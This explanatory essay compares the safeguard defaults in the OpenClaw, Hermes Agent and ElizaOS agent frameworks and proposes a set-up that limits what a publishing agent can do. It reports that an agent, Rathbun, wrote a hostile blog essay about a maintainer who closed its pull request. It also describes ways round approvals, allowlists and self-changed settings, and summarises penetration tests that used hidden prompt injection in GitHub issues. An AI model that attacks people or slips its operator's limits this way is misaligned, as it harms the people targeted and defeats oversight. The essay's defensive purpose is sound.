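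Marks and colleagues set out a range of views, from one in which the model only simulates the character to one in which the model has goals of its own and merely acts the part. In one experiment, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to continue a user's message about a coin flip, where heads meant a harmless task and tails meant helping to poison a city's water. It continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The Assistant's preferences had apparently affected text that wasn't in the Assistant's voice. The researchers don't think such observations settle which view is right.

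The argument for trusting only external limits is convincing for actions the agent doesn't need to take, but much weaker for harm within its job, because permission to write a helpful comment is also permission to write a nasty one. People who make this argument plan for the worst case, as Hermes Agent's security policy does. An operator can't inspect a character the way they can inspect a token's permissions, and a character that behaved well in 30 tests may misbehave in the 31st. Revoking the token works whatever the agent's character.

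Which view fits better depends largely on what the agent is for. A coding agent can do its work with a narrowly scoped access token and no blog, so external limits can remove most of the harm, and its character matters mainly in the comments it leaves. Much more depends on the model when a persona chats with strangers all day, because permissions can't block cruel replies while allowing kind ones, and the operator won't read every message. That operator should choose a model for its behaviour under provocation before working on the persona's voice, and test that behaviour again before switching to a cheaper model.

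## What hobbyist frameworks offer and what is switched on

External limits protect people only when they are switched on, and a hobbyist who has just installed an agent has only the limits its developers switched on by default. In OpenClaw, Hermes Agent and ElizaOS, these defaults mostly protect the operator's own computer. None of the three has a ready-made step that holds a public post until the operator approves it.

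| Safeguard | OpenClaw (November 2026) | Hermes Agent (November to December 2026) | ElizaOS's X plugin (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted permissions | Settings; shell commands on the operator's machine are unrestricted by default | Settings; some credential files are off limits by default, but the list of forbidden commands starts empty | Switches; new posts are off by default, replies are on |
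| Approval of shell commands | Built in, off by default | Built in, on by default for commands that look destructive | No setting listed |
| Approval of public posts | Code the operator writes | Code the operator writes | Code the operator writes |
| Outbound screening | Code the operator writes | Code the operator writes | Code the operator writes |
| Rate and timing limits | Code, apart from the schedule on which the agent wakes | Code the operator writes | Built in: 90 to 180 minutes between new posts, but no daily cap |

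These entries will age quickly, since two of the three frameworks changed their defaults or their advice during 2026.

### OpenClaw: no prompts by default

The May 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* called running shell commands without prompts "YOLO" (you only live once) and described it as the default on the operator's machine "unless you tighten it explicitly". By July, OpenClaw's documentation had a section headed "Recommended default", which told operators of coding agents to use the automatic reviewer. Despite the heading, the reviewer was off until the operator enabled it with a command. In November, the documentation still gave the same advice, but without that heading.

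According to the late November version of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, commands on the operator's machine still run by default with full access and no approval prompts, while commands in a sandbox are denied by default. A preset called "cautious" allows commands on an allowlist, prompts for approval of all others and refuses them if nobody answers. The operator can apply it with one command after stopping the Gateway.

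All of this governs shell commands, so an operator who wants to approve public posts needs a separate hook that recognises them. OpenClaw can label an approval request as an "external-post" and show where the post would go and whether it is public, but the label is only for display. The plugin that requests approval has to supply the label, and adding it doesn't trigger a request.

OpenClaw sends approval requests from scheduled jobs only to its own apps and control panel, or to other programs built to handle approvals, and never to a chat. If none of those is connected, it refuses the request immediately. The operator can answer "always allow", which lets the same job run the identical command again. By default, this permission lasts until the operator revokes it or changes the job. The command that uploads a blog is often the same whatever the new post says, so approving one harmless post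 this way could presumably let later ones through. OpenClaw still requests approval for commands that name a file whose contents can change, but an upload command may not name one.

An agent can also ask the framework to change its lasting settings. According to OpenClaw's *Session permission modes*, permitted changes take effect without a prompt if the agent effectively has full access, which it can get from the defaults. The operator can require approval by setting `tools.openclaw.autoApproveChanges` to false. The agent then needs a person's approval to reverse that setting through the same tool, though it might be able to do so through an unrestricted shell.

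### Hermes Agent: prompts for destructive commands

Hermes Agent is stricter about shell commands. In April 2026, a copy of its documentation on Mintlify listed the default approval mode as "manual", in which a person answers every prompt. By August, Nous Research's *Secure Hermes on a Work Machine* listed it as "smart". In this mode, a second model approves low-risk commands, refuses dangerous ones and passes uncertain cases to the operator. According to Nous Research, an unanswered request expires after 300 seconds and the command doesn't run. Scheduled jobs can't wait for an answer, so by default the framework refuses any of their commands that would need one.

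The prompts appear only for commands that match a list of dangerous patterns, such as deleting folders, formatting disks and stopping system services. None of the patterns covers publishing. Hermes Agent also skips the check when commands run in a container, a type of sandbox, because, according to Nous Research, destructive commands there can't harm the host machine. That reasoning is fair for the machine, but Rathbun's operator also had a sandbox, and it didn't protect Shambaugh.

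The convenience command `hermes approvals suggest` could increase the risk. It goes through the operator's past approvals and proposes commands to allow permanently. It never proposes recursive deletion, however often the operator has approved it, but the first proposal in Nous Research's example is `git push *`, "approved 14x". That pattern covers the usual command for uploading to GitHub, which can also publish a blog. A proposal takes effect only if the operator accepts it, so the operator still has a chance to notice a risky one.

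Hermes Agent also comes with a skill (a set of instructions for using a particular program) for X. Its commands, listed in Nous Research's *Xurl*, include posting, replying and sending private messages. The skill's instructions are to confirm the target and the user's intent before any such action, but they are only text in the model's context, with the same weakness as the line in OpenClaw's default persona file. The skill can't post until the operator has registered an app with X and logged in, so an operator who doesn't want the agent on X can skip that setup.

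For an operator who does, Hermes Agent has good building blocks:

- **Deny rules.** The operator can list command patterns that the framework always blocks, even in containers or with prompts off. A rule against `xurl post *` would stop ordinary posts. It would miss a post that the agent sends as a raw request through the same program, and Nous Research warns that scripts can get round these rules.
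- **A hook on tool calls.** In Nous Research's *Event Hooks*, the `pre_tool_call` hook can block a call or send it for approval, and rate limiting is one of the suggested uses. If the operator's code crashes or takes too long, the framework blocks the call.
- **A hook on replies.** The `transform_llm_output` hook can replace the model's final reply before delivery. Here a crash has the opposite effect, because the framework logs the error and carries on, so a broken screen would presumably let the original text out.

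A screen for posts on X should therefore go on the tool call. The post's text is usually part of the command, so the hook can read it.

### ElizaOS: replies are on, posts are off

ElizaOS's plugin for X is built for agents that post on their own. According to ElizaOS's *Developer Guide*, as of May 2026, the main settings were:

| Setting | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `TWITTER_POST_ENABLE` | false | The agent doesn't write new posts on its own |
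| `TWITTER_DRY_RUN` | false | When the agent does write a post, it is real |
| `TWITTER_POST_INTERVAL_MIN` and `MAX` | 90 and 180 minutes | About 8 to 16 posts a day once posting is on |
| `TWITTER_SEARCH_ENABLE` | true | The agent monitors its feed for posts to answer |
| `TWITTER_AUTO_RESPOND_MENTIONS` and `REPLIES` | true | The agent answers people who mention it or reply to it |
| `TWITTER_MAX_INTERACTIONS_PER_RUN` | 10 | Up to 10 interactions every 15 to 30 minutes |

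The agent can already answer strangers while posting is off, so an operator who checks only that setting may wrongly assume it is silent. At ten interactions per run, it could make 480 to 960 a day, far more than the 200 replies X permits an unverified account. The plugin's own rate limiter makes the plugin wait only when it reaches X's limits, so it adds no further protection.

In the guide's sample code, the plugin generates a post, checks its length and sends it. An operator would have to add an approval step. The closest feature is dry-run mode, which ElizaOS describes as logging posts without sending them. The operator can read the log and publish the good ones by hand. The guide's code shows the dry-run check for new posts but doesn't show how replies work, so the operator should test replies separately or switch them off.

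ElizaOS also lets a character file, which defines the persona, override settings on the operator's machine. The guide's example turns posting on and shortens its minimum interval to 60 minutes. Anyone who downloads a character from a stranger should read its settings as well as its biography. An operator running a persona-swap test on ElizaOS has to keep these settings the same in every character file.

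### How settings go wrong

Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, show that professional developers also make mistakes with allowlists and approvals. The researchers, from IBM, attacked two commercial agent products in 2025. One was a GitHub assistant with a list of permitted shell commands. Its developers had banned an option that let one permitted command run other programs, but left a similar option available, and the researchers used such gaps to run their own commands. The developers also took tagging an issue as the user's consent to everything the agent then did, but an attacker could hide instructions in the issue from a person reading the page.

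Those were deliberate attacks on companies' products. A hobbyist is more likely to misunderstand a setting, and the frameworks offer plenty of opportunities:

- **Several layers.** In OpenClaw, the framework's configuration, the machine's approval policy, the session's permission mode, the sandbox and the list of available tools can all affect whether a command runs. The stricter of the first two normally wins, but a session with explicit full access can override the machine's policy. OpenClaw has a command, `openclaw exec-policy show`, just to work out the result.
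- **Defaults that skip some runs.** An OpenClaw operator can choose a stricter mode for new sessions. It applies to sessions the operator starts, but autonomous runs don't receive it. An agent like Rathbun would do most of its work without it.
- **Similar names.** The posting switch is `TWITTER_POST_ENABLE` in ElizaOS's guide and `TWITTER_ENABLE_POST` in another ElizaOS document. An operator who sets the wrong one to false may change nothing.
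- **Old instructions.** OpenClaw has replaced two of the settings in its May documentation with a single one, and it rejects some configurations that mix the two. A tutorial from spring may fail or, worse, describe a default that has changed.
- **Examples that people copy.** A sample bot from ElizaOS turns on autonomous posting and makes the first post as soon as it starts. Dry run is off unless the person copying the code adds it.

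None of this documentation reports how many operators change the defaults, so any estimate of which settings hobbyists use is a guess. The statistics on Claude Code users cover a different product with different defaults, and many of those users are professionals. The known cases involve people whose agents caused trouble, so they are a poor sample. Most hobbyists probably keep the default until it annoys them, but the evidence for this is only a handful of cases.

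### Which safeguards survive a busy week

Hobbyists have jobs, go on holiday and lose interest, so the ranking below gives most weight to what happens when the operator stops paying attention. The times are rough estimates for someone comfortable with a command line.

| Rank | Safeguard | Set-up | Daily attention | When attention lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Separate account with a narrow token | Under an hour | None | It keeps working until the token expires, and then the agent loses access |
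| 2 | Drafts instead of posts | An hour or two | A few minutes | Drafts pile up and nothing goes out |
| 3 | Automatic halt | An hour or two | One check-in | The agent stops |
| 4 | Daily cap | An hour or two | None | A few posts go out each day, and any of them could be harmful |
| 5 | Hold on posts that name people | An evening, with testing | Reading what it holds | Held posts wait, but posts it misses go out |
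| 6 | Approval of each shell command | Minutes | Dozens of prompts | The operator clicks "allow", or the work stops |

Approval of shell commands ranks last, although it is the easiest control to switch on and the one the frameworks have developed most. It is worth having because it helps protect the computer, but it adds little protection for the people an agent writes about and takes up attention needed for reviewing drafts.

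### A minimum set-up

For a coding agent like Rathbun, an operator can get most of the protection from one small publishing program. The program runs under a different user account or on another machine, so the agent can't edit it, and only the program has the credentials to publish.

1. **Account and token.** The agent gets its own GitHub account and a token that can only upload code to its copies of the projects it works on. It can't open a pull request, comment or update a blog with this token.
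2. **Drafts.** The agent saves blog posts and pull requests in a drafts folder. The operator moves the good ones to a second folder that the agent can't write to, and the program publishes only from there.
3. **Hold on named people.** The program can post short comments without review, unless they name someone outside the operator's list. It also holds any comment on a pull request that a maintainer has closed, because a comment there can attack the maintainer without naming them.
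4. **Daily cap.** Comments that skip review have a burst allowance of one and a rate of two a day.
5. **Automatic halt.** If the operator hasn't confirmed the list of recent public actions for a day, the program stops publishing and shuts down the framework.

If the operator disappears, the agent can publish at most three unreviewed comments before the halt, and no blog posts or pull requests. Rathbun's essay would have stayed in the drafts folder, and the program would have held the comment linking to it because the pull request was closed. The agent can still put an insult in the description of a code change, which appears on any pull request already open, or in a file in its public copy of the project. Far fewer people would read either than read the blog.

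The program might take a weekend to write and test. A coding agent could write most of it, but the operator should read the code and install it themselves.

Each framework also needs a few settings. In OpenClaw, the operator should put the agent's shell in a sandbox that can't reach the publishing program, and require approval for configuration changes. In Hermes Agent, the operator should leave the X skill without credentials and keep any broader GitHub token out of the container, since Nous Research warns that code running there can read whatever the operator passes in. An ElizaOS operator can start with dry run on and automatic replies off, and publish from the log by hand. Changing those two settings takes two minutes and no programming.

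Someone who won't do all this should start with the token and the drafts. If that makes the agent too dull, they could let it chat freely in a private channel whose members have agreed to this.

### An operator who switches everything off

Both OpenClaw and Hermes Agent make it easy to turn off approval prompts. OpenClaw's "yolo" preset turns them off and, if one still appears and nobody answers, allows the command. In Hermes Agent, typing `/yolo` turns the prompts off for the current session and shows a warning in the status bar. On messaging platforms, the prompts return when the operator starts a new conversation. A short list of catastrophic commands, such as wiping the whole disk, stays blocked in every mode, but there is no comparable list for what an agent may publish about people.

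Many operators who turn on YOLO mode are probably just tired of being interrupted. The minimum set-up still protects others from their agents, because YOLO mode doesn't expand a GitHub token's permissions or change a program that runs elsewhere. This is a practical reason to put the important limits outside the framework, where they stay in place when an operator turns off the interruptions.

Better defaults would help the same people. If a framework held every public post by default, even a careless operator would have to choose to turn that off. Developers have a reason to resist, since a new user whose agent won't post may think the software is broken. But ElizaOS ships with new posts switched off, so a cautious default is possible even in a framework whose purpose is posting.

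None of this stops an operator who wants to cause harm. The frameworks are free software, so that operator could even remove a default from the code.

### What platforms and communities can still enforce

Matplotlib's rule that a human must understand each contribution doesn't depend on the operator's settings. It gives a maintainer a reason to close a pull request without debating the code. But volunteers can't easily tell whether a human understands a change, because an agent can answer technical questions about it fluently. The rule kept Rathbun's code out but gave the maintainers no authority over the agent's blog.

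GitHub's terms allow an automated account if a person sets it up, accepts the terms and takes responsibility for what it does. This gives GitHub grounds to act against the account after a complaint, but it doesn't identify that person to the target.

In 2026, GitHub also gave maintainers settings to turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators. The second setting would have stopped Rathbun from submitting its change, so there would have been no rejection for it to react to. But it would also have kept out newcomers, for whom Shambaugh had reserved that task. The setting covers only the project's own page, so an agent could still write about the project's maintainers elsewhere for some other reason.

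An operator needs a developer account to run a bot through X's programming interface, and ElizaOS tells users to apply for one and wait for approval. X can turn down a suspicious application before the bot's first post. But it approves a stated purpose, and an agent set up for a harmless purpose can still attack someone.

Most other enforcement, such as hiding a comment or suspending an account, starts with a complaint, and by then somebody has usually read the post. A project could act earlier by asking for the name of a person responsible for the agent before anyone reviews its first pull request. An operator could lie, but a careless one would probably give a real contact.
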